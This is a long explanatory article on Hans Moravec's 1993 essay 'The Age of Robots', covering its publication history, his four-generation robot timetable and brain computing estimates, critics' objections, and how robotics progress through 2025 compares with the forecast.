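# Hans Moravec's "The Age of Robots" (1993): the forecast and how it has fared

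## The essay, the conference and the book that grew out of it

*The Age of Robots* (1993), by Hans Moravec, is an essay of about 8,500 words on the future of robots and humanity. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, expected a mass-produced, general-purpose robot in the decade after 2000. Three more generations would follow, one per decade, and by about 2040 the machines would match human beings. After that, he predicted, humanity would live in retirement on the income of robot industries. The machines' descendants, together with any humans who chose to become like them, would leave for space and surpass everyone who stayed behind. He delivered the essay in 1994 as the keynote of Extro 1, the first conference of the Extropy Institute. Four years later, much of it reappeared in his book *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*.

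### Moravec in 1993

Moravec was 44 in June 1993, the date on the essay, and had built robots since childhood. According to his curriculum vitae, *Hans P. Moravec*, he made the first at age ten from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor. For his 1980 Stanford doctorate, he got a robot with a television camera to cross cluttered obstacle courses in about five hours, under the remote control of a large computer. In the preface to his later book, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he recalled an argument from those years with John McCarthy, the founder of the Stanford laboratory. McCarthy, who worked on reasoning, held that existing computers needed only the right programs to be fully intelligent. Moravec did not believe this. He worked on vision, where a single camera image contains a million points to make sense of.

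From 1980 Moravec ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, largely on military research money, and in 1993 he became a Principal Research Scientist there. During a sabbatical at the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, from October 1991 to August 1992, he wrote a very fast program for mapping a robot's surroundings in three dimensions. He was therefore working on one of the components that the first generation of robots in his forecast would need.

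Outside robotics, people knew Moravec for *Mind Children* (Harvard University Press, 1988). In it he argued that human minds could move into computers within about fifty years, and that intelligent machines would be humanity's children in the sense that mattered most. Over the next few years he defended this view in public, against the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum in 1990, and in a joint television interview with the physicist Roger Penrose in 1991. None of this seems to have hurt his standing with engineers. In March 1993 he was one of four keynote speakers at a NASA symposium in Ohio on far-term ideas, each chosen for major contributions in two different fields.

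### The Extropians and Extro 1

The Extropians were transhumanists, who wanted to use technology to take human beings past their present physical and mental limits. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, the movement began when a graduate student at the University of Southern California, who changed his name from O'Connor to Max More, founded the journal *Extropy* with a fellow student, T.O. Morrow. The title means the opposite of entropy, and More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, used it for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. The Extropians hoped for much longer lives, greater mental and physical powers, and settlement in space, and they trusted markets to bring these about. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the London *Observer*, described a boundlessly optimistic Californian cult whose members wanted to be immortal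 and to privatize the oceans and the air.

Moravec was an obvious guest because he had already written for *Extropy* twice, on time travel and computing in 1992 and on minds in cyberspace in 1993. His economics fit less well, since in his essay the state taxes the robot companies and pays everyone a pension from the proceeds. When Dike Blair pressed him in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* on who would benefit from labor-saving machines, he answered that redistribution was the only solution he could see, "despite my free-market reflexes".

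The conference met at the Sheraton in Sunnyvale, California, from 30 April to 1 May 1994. Whitaker (1994), *Pre-Extro I conference party 29 April 94*, gives these dates. It is an invitation to a potluck supper that Russell Whitaker sent to several mailing lists the day before the conference opened. Moravec's curriculum vitae gives the same dates and lists his keynote on 30 April. The Extropy Institute's events page, *Conferences & Summits*, gives the first day as 20 April, which must be a misprint. Moravec gave a lecture with the same title as the keynote at St. Thomas University in St. Paul, Minnesota, that day. The rest of the Sunnyvale program ranged from the endocrinology of aging to cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), and included a panel on how to avoid dogmatism.

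Only the text of the keynote is documented. Carnegie Mellon's entry for the printed version, Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1994), places it on pages 84 to 100 of the proceedings, which More edited. Moravec may have departed from the text when he spoke, though probably not by much. He said of an earlier lecture, to the American Library Association in 1992, that he had written the text beforehand and that the talk was similar. A German translation of the essay had come out before the Extropians' conference, in March 1994, in *GDI Impuls*, the quarterly of an economic institute in Zurich. In July Moravec gave the lecture at a science fiction convention in Pittsburgh.

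### The plan of the essay

Moravec begins by noting that artificial intelligence programs played grandmaster chess while robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He then describes four generations of "universal robots", which would run different programs for different physical tasks, as a personal computer does for data. He gives each generation a decade, a computing power in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), an animal for comparison and a new ability. The reptile-class robots of 2000 to 2010 can move about and handle things, the mammal class learns, the primate class simulates the world around it before acting, and the human class of 2030 to 2040 reasons. More than half of the essay is about how these robots would affect people. "The Short Run", set in the early 2000s, deals with lost jobs and how people without work could still have an income. "The Medium Run", set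 around 2050, covers life in retirement and the laws that voters would require engineers to build into robot companies. "The Long Run", which starts in 2100, follows the "Exes", former humans and former companies that have left Earth and its laws and redesign themselves as they please.

### From *The Universal Robot* to *Robot*

Little of the first half was new in 1993. Moravec had lectured in Glasgow on "Robot Evolution 2000:2040" in September 1990, so the beginning and end of the timetable are at least that old. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) set out the same four stages in the same four decades, under the headings "The Dumb Robot", "Learning", "Imagery" and "Reasoning". Two years later he reused its abstract, changing a few words and adding a sentence at the end, along with whole paragraphs on the history of the field and the computing power of the brain. He published the text in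 the science fiction magazine *Analog*, in the *Siemens Review* in several languages, and in the proceedings of the NASA symposium.

Moravec changed two things between the 1991 and 1993 versions. In 1991 he gave a computing power only for the first generation, a billion operations per second, and for the others wrote only of "more powerful computers" and "another big increase". The 1993 version gives a figure for every generation, which makes it much easier to test. He also replaced the ending. The 1991 version closes with a scene from *Mind Children* in which a robot surgeon moves a patient's mind into a computer, layer by layer, while the patient is awake. Just before it, only a few sentences describe society at large, where machines run the companies and meek humans live on a nature preserve that space industry pays for. In 1993 he cut the surgery to a passing reference and expanded the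 sentences on society into the three "runs".

The new material most likely came from a book in progress. In a note that circulated with the text of *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), Moravec told readers to expect a sequel to *Mind Children*, titled *The Age of Mind*, from Bantam in about a year, "if I work a little harder than thus far". Blair saw the manuscript while Bantam was planning to publish it early in 1994, and found in it the four robot generations, the retirement of humanity and the Exes. One sentence in the essay also reads like a leftover from the book. Moravec writes that "later we'll see" some cheap and clean ways of moving massive amounts of material to and from Earth, but the essay never returns to the subject, whereas *The Age of Mind* had a space elevator in its fourth chapter.

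Bantam never published the book. Tom Easton, the book columnist of *Analog*, wrote in *Moravec's Mind Age* (1997) that Moravec had sent him a manuscript titled *Mind Age: Transcendence Through Robots* a couple of years earlier. Easton reviewed it but set the review aside when Bantam canceled the project. He gave no reason for the cancellation. His summary shows that the manuscript already contained much of the eventual book: an update on robotics, a long treatment of the economics of full automation, adventurous people leaving for space or cyberspace, and finally a universe turned into computing machinery. The last chapter went through the standard objections to thinking machines, on the model of Alan Turing's 1950 paper.

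Moravec's *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994) is a shorter version of the essay under the same headings, and his *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995) opens with the same history in nearly the same words. The 1993 essay gives the human-class robot 3,000,000 MIPS, less than a third of what Moravec allots to a human brain a few pages earlier. This was probably a slip, since the 1994 version gives 30,000,000, which fits both the brain estimate and the roughly thirtyfold step between the other generations.

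By April 1997 Moravec had a new publisher, Oxford University Press, and was rewriting the book to meet a September deadline. Easton (1997), in *H. Moravec update (II)*, passed on Moravec's report that the figures were taking most of his time and that recent developments in the field called for a lot of new text. His editor found the title *Mind Age* too ambiguous. Moravec was trying out *Robot, Being*, a pun that readers would get only in the last chapter, and also liked *Mind Fire*, though he admitted it would need explaining. The September date slipped by more than a year. *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* came out in November 1998, and his page for the book, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, lists reviews from that autumn onward.

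### What the book kept and what it added

The middle chapters of *Robot* expand the essay. Chapter 4, "Universal Robots", covers the generations of robots, and Moravec's online preview of it, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 4* (1998), lists "The Age of Robots, June 1993" among the related articles. The preview starts with a more modest machine than the essay did, a small vacuum cleaner that maps a home in three dimensions. Its more intelligent descendants take on further jobs until one of them can be called a universal robot. Chapter 5 has the same title as the essay. Moravec revised the dates and computing figures for the book, and *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) puts the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, ten times the 1993 estimate.

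Moravec changed the essay's account of the far future least when he wrote the book. Fehlinger (2001), in *Disquieting transhumanism*, copied out passages from "The Long Run (2100 and Beyond)", which begins on page 143 of the book, to show another member of a mailing list how grim they were. The passages repeat the essay's sentences with small edits. "Different than" has become "different from", and a comparison with the microscopic creatures in pond water no longer mentions protozoa. Humans who "dally too long on slow Earth" still get eaten. The largest change in these passages concerns the few who escape beyond the solar system. The essay compares them to hatchling turtles crossing a beach under hungry birds. The book keeps the comparison but adds that they first spend their severance pay on fast starships. Moravec also added a section called "Coddling Earth", where he warns that the comfortable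 life of those who stay cannot last.

Moravec added a good deal to this core that is not in the essay. The first three chapters cover the strain that technological change puts on people whose instincts date from tribal villages, the state of robotics, and the growth of computing power. The last two go well past the point where the essay stops. In chapter 6, robots colonize space in a wave and leave behind matter that does nothing but think. In chapter 7, this "Mind Fire" crosses the universe, and physical law gives way to purposes and interpretations. Some of these ideas predate the essay. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec had already imagined the inhabited universe becoming one great computer, and calculated how many simulated cities would fit into the atoms of the solar system. The abstract of the 1993 essay also ends with coarse nature converted into "fine-grained purposeful thought", but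 the essay itself doesn't get that far.

In *Moravec's "Robot"*, Greg Burch (1998) recommended the book as a record of the field and noted that Moravec had worked out the four generations in more detail than in *Mind Children*. Burch was a director of the Extropy Institute and comfortable with long-range speculation, but even he had misgivings about the last third of the book and thought that the novelist Greg Egan had made more entertaining use of such ideas.

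## Moravec's case for the timetable

### Why seeing is harder than reasoning

Moravec opens his essay and his case for the timetable by contrasting programs that reason well with robots that fumble with blocks. By 1965 computers could prove theorems and solve calculus problems, yet the first robots with cameras and arms did worse than a six-month-old child. In 1993 Carnegie Mellon's best chess computers still needed somebody to type in the moves, because a robot that could find and move the pieces was complicated and unreliable.

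Moravec explained the gap by evolution. Animals have competed at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the human brain have become very efficient at both. People don't notice the skill because everyone has it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are bad at it, though this wasn't apparent until there were computers to compare them with. By Moravec's rough estimate in *The Universal Robot*, an average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. His example for arithmetic was the calculation of pi. William Shanks finished the best hand calculation in 1873 after several years of work. It ran to 707 digits, but every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a new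 computer produced more than a billion digits during a few months of testing.

In Moravec's view, the brain has plenty of raw power, but evolution has committed it to work other than arithmetic. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) imagined a mad computer designer who rewires a brain into ten billion arithmetic circuits, each doing a hundred calculations a second. The brain's owner would then outperform an early computer at arithmetic by a factor of a million.

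This view determined his choice of method. Cybernetics, which copied nervous systems directly, was slow because examining a working brain is tedious. Top-down AI had imitated some reasoning, which he reckoned was about one millionth of the problem. He favored the bottom-up route, in which engineers add abilities to robots in roughly the order animals acquired them. Evolution reached human intelligence in small steps, and every step was an animal that could survive. Engineers could therefore do without a great theory of the mind, provided each robot along the way was useful enough to sell. They could also look at animals and brains for hints.

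### The retina estimate

If perception and movement are most of the problem, the date depends on how much computing they take. Moravec looked for a piece of nervous tissue whose work programmers had already duplicated, and he found it in the retina. Besides detecting light, the retina picks out edges and motion, and robot vision programs do the same. The 1993 essay gives only the results. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, went through the steps. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, each reporting on one small patch of the image about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such report. The retina's work therefore comes to:

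1,000,000 patches × 10 reports per second × 100 instructions = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second

That is 1,000 MIPS, the power of an average supercomputer in 1993. Moravec multiplies this by ten thousand to estimate the whole brain's computing power at ten trillion operations per second, or 10,000,000 MIPS.

The estimate is for programs that reproduce the tissue's results by any efficient method. Simulating the neurons themselves would probably take more computing power. Moravec's later version of the estimate allots each neuron about 1,000 instructions per second, though a real neuron can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses in that time. He assumed that a good program could do the work of a thousand neurons at a time.

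The first half of the calculation draws on work that Moravec knew firsthand. The step from retina to brain is much shakier. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that he had originally scaled up by the number of neurons. But his 1998 article counts 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio of only a thousand, which implies one trillion operations per second for the brain. This method would give ten trillion only if the brain had a trillion neurons.

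Moravec wrote that for most of the century, machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years, which means doubling every two years. In the 1994 version of the essay, he equated a brain with ten thousand supercomputers or a million personal computers. A millionfold improvement takes forty years at this rate, so a personal computer would match a brain in the mid-2030s, within the decade he gives for human-class robots. A single supercomputer would match one by about 2020, but he did not expect anyone to put a supercomputer in a robot. Moravec (2003) pointed out in *Robots, After All* that a mobile robot's computer could at best replace a driver, whose work was worth perhaps $10 an hour, while supercomputer time cost at least $500.

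For the first generation of robots, the essay counts on computing power rising a thousandfold within the decade, from about 1 MIPS in 1990. That is double the historical pace, but Moravec's later writings give a reason to expect it. From 1960 to 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS because researchers kept moving to cheaper machines. According to Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, they went from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Once they stopped doing this, they would get the full benefit of faster chips. This part of the forecast held up well. The power available to a single AI program doubled every year after 1990 and reached 500 MIPS in 1998. The history also gave Moravec an answer to anyone who judged the next fifty years by the last fifty, since the computing power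 available to AI programs had not grown for thirty of those past years.

Moravec had some direct evidence that more computing power brought better perception. At 1 MIPS, programs could track a white line, and at 10 MIPS they could track a patch of gray shading, which was enough to guide a smart bomb. At 100 MIPS they could follow a road, and by 1,000 MIPS they could coarsely perceive three-dimensional space. Beyond about 10,000 MIPS he had no data, so for mammals, primates and people he relied on brain size alone.

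### The four generations

The essay's timetable applies the historical growth rate to robots. A thousandfold increase in twenty years is about thirtyfold in ten, which is the increase from one generation of robots to the next. The last column shows the supercomputers Moravec expected the robots' manufacturers to use.

| Decade | Robot's power (MIPS) | Animal | New ability | Factory supercomputers (MIPS) |
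|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | General perception, manipulation and mobility | 100,000 |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning on board | 3,000,000 |
| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | World modeling | 100,000,000 |
| 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | Human | Reasoning | Not given |

The 3,000,000 in the last row is apparently a slip for 30,000,000. Second- and third-generation robots each have about a third of the computing power of the factory supercomputers that served the previous generation. The fourth generation fits this pattern at 30,000,000 MIPS, but at 3,000,000 it would have only about a thirtieth.

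The factory computers drive the whole sequence. In each generation, supercomputers at the factory, supervised by humans, do something that the robots cannot yet do themselves. Ten years later, the robots can do it with their own onboard computers.

First-generation robots would be roughly human in size and shape so that they could work in human spaces. They would have to manage stairs or be stuck on one floor. With 1,000 MIPS, a robot could keep a coarse map of its surroundings as it drove. When it stopped, the same computer could make a fine map of the work in front of it, find objects and control an arm. For everything else, the robot would depend on programs from software suppliers, written for jobs from housecleaning to hooking rugs. The suppliers would train modules on supercomputers to recognize and grasp particular things, then build the programs from these modules. The robot would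 learn almost nothing. In Moravec's 1991 example, it bangs its elbow while chopping beef for Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen, and the owner has to find it somewhere else to work or beg the manufacturer for a fix.

A second-generation robot would solve this problem by itself after a few false starts. Its program would offer alternatives at each step, such as chopping with the right hand or the left, and each alternative would have a weight. Separate conditioning programs would lower an action's weight if the robot then hit something and raise it if the job went quickly. An owner could also train the robot by saying "good" and "bad". Many conditioning programs would interact in ways nobody could predict, and testing them on real robots would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so manufacturers would screen them in simulation first. Even supercomputers could not simulate a kitchen in full physical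 detail, so the simulator would use thousands of small models learned from working robots' experience, such as a model of how likely a certain grip is to lift a certain object.

The third generation would carry the simulator on board. A robot would have to recognize nearly everything it saw to call up the right model for each object. It could then run the simulation slightly ahead of real time, see that its elbow was about to hit a cabinet, and change course. Moravec called this "a kind of consciousness". The robot could rehearse a new dish many times in simulation and probably get it right at the first real attempt. It could also watch a person do a job and copy it. Complicated jobs would still need programs from outside, and by 2025 factory supercomputers would write these with theorem provers. The idea came from Shakey, a mobile robot of the late 1960s, which described its situation in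 sentences of logic and found a plan by proving a theorem. With 0.1 MIPS of computing power, Shakey could handle only a few blocks.

Fourth-generation robots would do this reasoning themselves, and understand language. If someone says the water is running in the bathtub, the robot adds the flow to its simulation, finds that the tub will overflow, and goes to turn off the tap. A purely verbal program would need a stored sentence saying that filling bathtubs overflow, and countless others for other situations. A few general principles in a simulator can replace them. The simulator could also catch bad reasoning, as Herbert Gelernter's 1959 geometry program did. Before trying to prove two triangles congruent, the program drew an example with random numbers, measured it, and gave up if the triangles didn't match. With these abilities, a robot could take an instruction as general as "earn a living"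 or "make a smarter robot" and work out the details.

This last machine would need top-down AI as well as robotics. Moravec expected top-down AI to go on perfecting reasoning and language in the meantime, and the simulator would connect the two fields by turning noisy camera images into the neatly labeled facts that reasoning programs need. The forecast thus requires both fields to succeed by the 2030s. It also requires somebody to build the models of everyday objects, which Moravec thought in 1999 would take thousands of programmers, as well as robots to gather the experience. The computing figures in the table don't indicate how long this work would take.

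### A larger brain, and Sandberg's objection

For *Robot*, Moravec changed how he scaled up from the retina to the brain. He now used volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion operations per second. One of his two checks on this figure used Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program spends about 16,000 instructions on each position. Deep Blue was therefore equivalent to some 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of the new estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game, but he had no measurement of that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would sound just as plausible.

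The other check uses memory. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, an extract from the book, Moravec (1998) assumed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes. Computers usually have about one megabyte per MIPS, so his memory and speed estimates agree. Case (2000), in *Progress in Robotics*, a review of the book for mathematicians, traced this ratio to what personal computer buyers would tolerate, which makes the ratio weak evidence about brains.

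When Moravec published the argument as an article, several readers replied. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether computing power was what held AI back. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who worked on computer models of the brain, thought the retina was a very uncertain basis for the estimate, because it is a flat, regular and highly optimized structure, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute far more. He also preferred scaling by neuron count rather than volume, which he believed would raise the figure. Scaling by neuron count actually lowers it to 1 to 10 million MIPS, given that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina.

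Sandberg's separate calculation does give a higher number. Neurons in the cortex seem to work in columns of about a hundred, and he estimated that there were around 100 million columns. If each connects to one percent of the others, there are 100 trillion links. At 100 signals per second on each link, and one instruction per signal, the brain needs 10^16 operations per second, or 10 billion MIPS. This is a hundred times the estimate in *Robot* and a thousand times the one in the essay. It is no more exact than Moravec's. Sandberg started from 30 billion cells, which would make 300 million columns, and if he had not rounded that down to 100 million, his answer would have been nine times higher.

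Moravec agreed that the retina was not typical and said he would use another structure if he had convincing programs to compare it with. He defended using volume by arguing that two small neurons use as much of the body's resources as one twice the size, so evolution should get the most computing out of each unit of tissue, however many cells that takes. Because the retina has to be thin and transparent, it might have become unusually efficient, which would make his estimate too high. The same constraints might instead have ruled out better designs found elsewhere in the brain, which would make it too low. He rejected counting signals altogether because he thought only the final result mattered, "not the fuss in doing it". He had tried that method in the early 1970s and got one trillion operations per second.

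Neither man could settle the figure, but the disagreement affects the date less than its size suggests. At the essay's growth rate, a doubling every two years, a hundredfold shortfall takes about 13 years to make up. If computing power doubles every year, as Moravec believed it did by the late 1990s, it takes less than seven. Even a thousandfold error in the essay's estimate would take only twenty years to make up at the slower rate and ten at the faster one. The growth rate matters more, because the millionfold gap between a personal computer and a brain closes in twenty years at the faster rate but takes forty at the slower one.

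### The schedule in *Robot* and after

In the preface to *Robot*, Moravec kept the four generations at a decade each, now likening them to a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. He expected factory vehicles that could work in unmapped areas by about 2000, small home vacuum cleaners by 2005 and universal robots by 2010, the end of the decade in which the essay had placed them. He put human competence forty years away, as he had in *Mind Children* ten years earlier, so the date moved ten years later. The target had also become harder. In 1988 he had meant a $10,000 computer, and in 1998 he meant a $1,000 one that had to match an estimate of the brain's computing power ten times as high. Together these changes require a hundred times more computing per dollar. An increase of that size takes between seven and 13 years, and the ten years he added fall within that range.

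Moravec's December 1999 article *Rise of the Robots* gives figures for each generation that fit the book's brain estimate. He revised them again in August 2003. The first row below uses the corrected figure for the fourth generation.

| Text | First universal robots | MIPS, first to fourth generation | Human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Age of Robots*, 1993 | 2000–2010 | 1,000; 30,000; 1 million; 30 million | 2030–2040 |
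| *Rise of the Robots*, 1999 | By 2010 | 5,000; 100,000; 5 million; 100 million | By 2040 |
| *Robots, After All*, 2003 | By 2020 | 10,000; 300,000; 10 million; 300 million | Before 2050 |

The human-level date in the last row comes from the version that Moravec (2003) published that October in *Communications of the ACM*. The change to 2020 was inconsistent. Moravec's slides for an October 2000 talk, *Robots*, already put universal robots in 2020, but his article that December returned to 2010. In 2008, *Rise of the Robots*, an updated version of the 1999 article in Scientific American, still gave the date as "perhaps by 2010", although the lizardlike robot now needed 20,000 MIPS.

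By 2003 the 1,000 MIPS that the essay had called for was common in personal computers, so slow computers do not explain the delay. Moravec's estimate for the brain stayed at about 100 million MIPS from 1998 on, but he lowered his estimate of what 1,000 MIPS could do. In 1993 he thought it was enough to match a reptile, and by 1999 only a guppy. Drawing on his experience with vision programs, he estimated by 1998 that finding objects in clutter would take 10,000 MIPS, though the essay had given that job to the 1,000-MIPS robot.

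Moravec also dated the robots by the pace of evolution. He estimated that computers were growing about ten million times faster than nervous systems had. In 2003 he compared the best robots to guppies, a level of brain evolution reached some 350 million years ago, and concluded that robots would need about 35 more years to reach the human level. The earlier preface to *Robot* gave numbers that fit his timetable less well. It compared robots to the tiny, insect-like ancestors of the vertebrates, and said that evolution took 300 million years to get from these to something like a lizard, then 150 million to a mouse, 70 million to a monkey and 50 million to a human. At ten million times that speed, the stages would take thirty, fifteen, seven and five years. Counted from 1998, robots would reach the lizard level in about 2028 and the human level in about 2055. Moravec kept his schedule of even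 decades because he had matched each animal's brain to the growth of computing power, but he admitted that the schedule was probably "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

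## Objections to the timetable, and the record to 2026

### Whether computing power sets the pace

Moravec's schedule assumes that AI improves about as fast as computers do. His best examples were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, where results had improved along with the machines. In March 1998 Hanson objected that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed limited by computing power. Those researchers worked instead on problems they thought were limited by knowledge, meaning how much information about the world a program had. If they were right, progress in chess did not indicate when a machine would have common sense.

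Hanson also asked whose computer mattered for progress. If progress depends on the typical researcher's computing power, a funding agency could speed it up by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest.

Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for supercomputers, and that the cheaper substitutes had disappointed. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running his mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, while the workstation on his desk delivered 20. If one percent of the laboratories got all the field's equipment, each would have a hundred times as much, or "about a seven year advantage". But he thought the political fallout would cost the field 90 percent of its funding. Hanson pointed out that by Moravec's own logic this would still be worth it.

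Moravec then wrote down a small model. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a 100-MIPS workstation. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a million times as much, and the cost of computing halves every year. A millionfold improvement takes about twenty halvings, so a thousand researchers with a workstation each succeed in year 20. If only *n* researchers share the same computing budget, each has more power and the wait is shorter:

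year of success = 20 − log₂(1,000 / *n*)

With 500 researchers the answer is year 19, with 125 it is year 17, and with ten it is year 14 after rounding up. Moravec didn't believe the year 14 figure. He thought AI would take a great deal of trial and error, more than ten people could manage in the time, and that luck "depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson answered that the model left this out, with no term for how many trials were needed or how the number of trials grew with researchers and MIPS. If extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough.

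Moravec partly conceded the objection about knowledge. He said that human intuition needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as trillions of operations per second, and that larger AI systems would require much more data gathering than anyone had yet attempted. He hoped that a commercial robot industry would do this work and pay for it. He also mentioned that "Microsoft or someone else" might decide to give its researchers far more computing power.

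The second possibility is closer to what happened. Companies bought the enormous computing power that large language models needed, and the models acquired the enormous knowledge they needed by learning to predict text that people had already written. But that text didn't record what fingers feel when they pick up a wet glass. Hanson's objection therefore applies most strongly to robots, whose developers still have to gather much of their data themselves.

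### Whether machines must master the physical world first

The other dispute is about the order in which machines gain abilities. Moravec's contrast between easy reasoning and hard perception is now known as Moravec's paradox. As an example, Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not outline the cats in a photograph as well as people do until the 2010s. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the generalization. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he writes that nobody has tested it empirically. He thinks it describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on and cannot predict what will be easy or hard for AI.

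Whether or not the general rule holds, the essay makes a narrower claim that can be tested. Moravec expected the bottom-up route to be the fastest. He thought reasoning programs would understand the physical world only after robots had built simulators from experience, which ordinary computer programs could then borrow. He accordingly dated a robot that can do housework about thirty years before a machine with general human competence. This doesn't contradict the claim that perception is harder, because the housework robot needed only reptile-level perception.

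### 2000–2010: the universal robot

The hardware for a generation of robots may exist before any laboratory demonstrates the ability, and a laboratory may demonstrate it long before anyone can buy the product. The accuracy of the essay's dates depends heavily on which of these three milestones is used to judge them.

| Promised ability and decade | Hardware | Laboratory | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
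| General perception, handling and mobility, 2000–2010 | On time | Slow, on selected tasks | Single-purpose vacuum cleaners |
| Learning on board, 2010–2020 | On time | Learning shown, mostly off the robot | No general-purpose robot |
| World modeling, 2020–2030 | Depends on what one counts | Partly shown | Not yet |
| Reasoning, 2030–2040 | Early, in data centers | Early, in software | Software only |

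Computers of 1,000 MIPS were common by 2003. Supercomputers were ahead of schedule. In the essay, Moravec expected robot manufacturers to have machines of about 3,000,000 MIPS by 2010. He noted in 2004 that Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers that year for about six million dollars and measured more than ten trillion operations per second, or 10,000,000 MIPS. The essay's estimate for a whole human brain was also 10,000,000 MIPS, but the Virginia Tech machine was not available for robotics.

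Robots for the home were late even before the decade began. Moravec (1998), in the *Preface* to *Robot*, wrote that the near-term projections of *Mind Children* had held up well "with one big exception": there were still no mobile utility robots to help around the house. He had hoped that the small companies selling cleaning, security and transport robots in the 1980s would move on to machines that could see their surroundings, but the companies failed. Moravec (2003), in the encyclopedia article *robotics*, explained that their robots often cost over $50,000 and needed expert installation, and that no company sold more than a few dozen in a decade. The most successful service robot, a mail cart that followed an invisible painted track along office floors, had sold about 3,000 units since the late 1970s.

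The home robot that did sell, the Roomba of 2002, owed little to Moravec's approach. Its maker, iRobot, was co-founded by Rodney Brooks of MIT, who had argued that robots should not build models of their surroundings. The Roomba spiraled across open floor, bounced along walls and backed away from stairs. Moravec said it had "a fraction of the wits of a beetle". The Roomba had no arm, ran only its cleaning program, and did not do the mapping for which the essay's robot needed 1,000 MIPS.

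By the end of the decade, laboratory robots could handle some household objects, but very slowly. In 2010 a team at Berkeley led by Jeremy Maitin-Shepard got a PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels, to fold towels it had never seen before. It succeeded in all fifty attempts, but took more than twenty minutes per towel. The PR2 cost about $400,000 and could not climb stairs, as Moravec's first generation was supposed to. It also had far more than 1,000 MIPS of computing power, so Moravec had underestimated either the computing power such tasks need or the work of writing the programs.

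### 2010–2020: learning from mistakes

Moravec expected second-generation robots to learn in two ways, by trial and error in the home and by practice in factory simulations. Researchers demonstrated both within the decade. At Google, Sergey Levine and colleagues (2016) ran up to 14 robot arms over two months and recorded more than 800,000 grasp attempts. A neural network trained on these attempts learned to predict whether a given gripper movement would end in a successful grasp. Moravec had listed nearly the same quantity among the things a good simulator would have to learn from real robots.

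For its 2019 robot hand, OpenAI trained a neural network in simulation. A simulation cannot exactly reproduce a real object's friction and weight, so the researchers varied such properties at random until the network could handle nearly any combination. After the equivalent of some 13,000 years of practice, the network controlled a real hand well enough to solve a Rubik's Cube, succeeding on 20 percent of the hardest scrambles and 60 percent of easier ones. An ordinary solving program chose the moves, and the network learned only how to carry them out.

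In both cases most of the learning took place on large computers outside the robot, as in the essay's first generation. No manufacturer sold a household robot that could learn a range of chores from its owner saying "good" and "bad". Moravec had also expected second-generation robots to find jobs everywhere and perhaps become the largest industry on Earth, but neither happened.

Moravec was right about learning from trial and error, but he backed the wrong method. The essay lists neural networks among the useful techniques, but in his 1998 exchange with the commentators he said that more specialized methods seemed "much superior for robots". In his encyclopedia article, he complained that neural networks needed huge numbers of examples and forgot old lessons when they learned new ones, and he judged them useful in limited areas. They did need many examples, but Google's robot arms and OpenAI's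 simulator showed that it was possible to supply them.

### 2020–2030: robots that model their world

The third generation still has more than three years left. Its robots need to recognize objects and to simulate what happens next.

Recognition has improved greatly. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence published π0.5, a neural network that controls wheeled robots with two arms. The researchers tested it in homes outside its training data, where it cleared dishes and tidied bedrooms, sometimes working for ten minutes or more. It also made mistakes and had to try again. Moravec had expected somebody to train a separate module for each kind of object. Physical Intelligence instead started with a general model of images and text, then trained it further on data from robots in about a hundred homes.

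Simulation has advanced less. Meta's V-JEPA 2, of June 2025, is a learned world model that predicts a compressed description of how a scene will change, rather than a picture. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. Arms in two unfamiliar laboratories could then pick up and place objects by trying out possible movements in the model and choosing the best. Moravec had proposed previewing actions in this way, but he called for a simulation slightly faster than real time, and the robot needed about 16 seconds to plan each movement.

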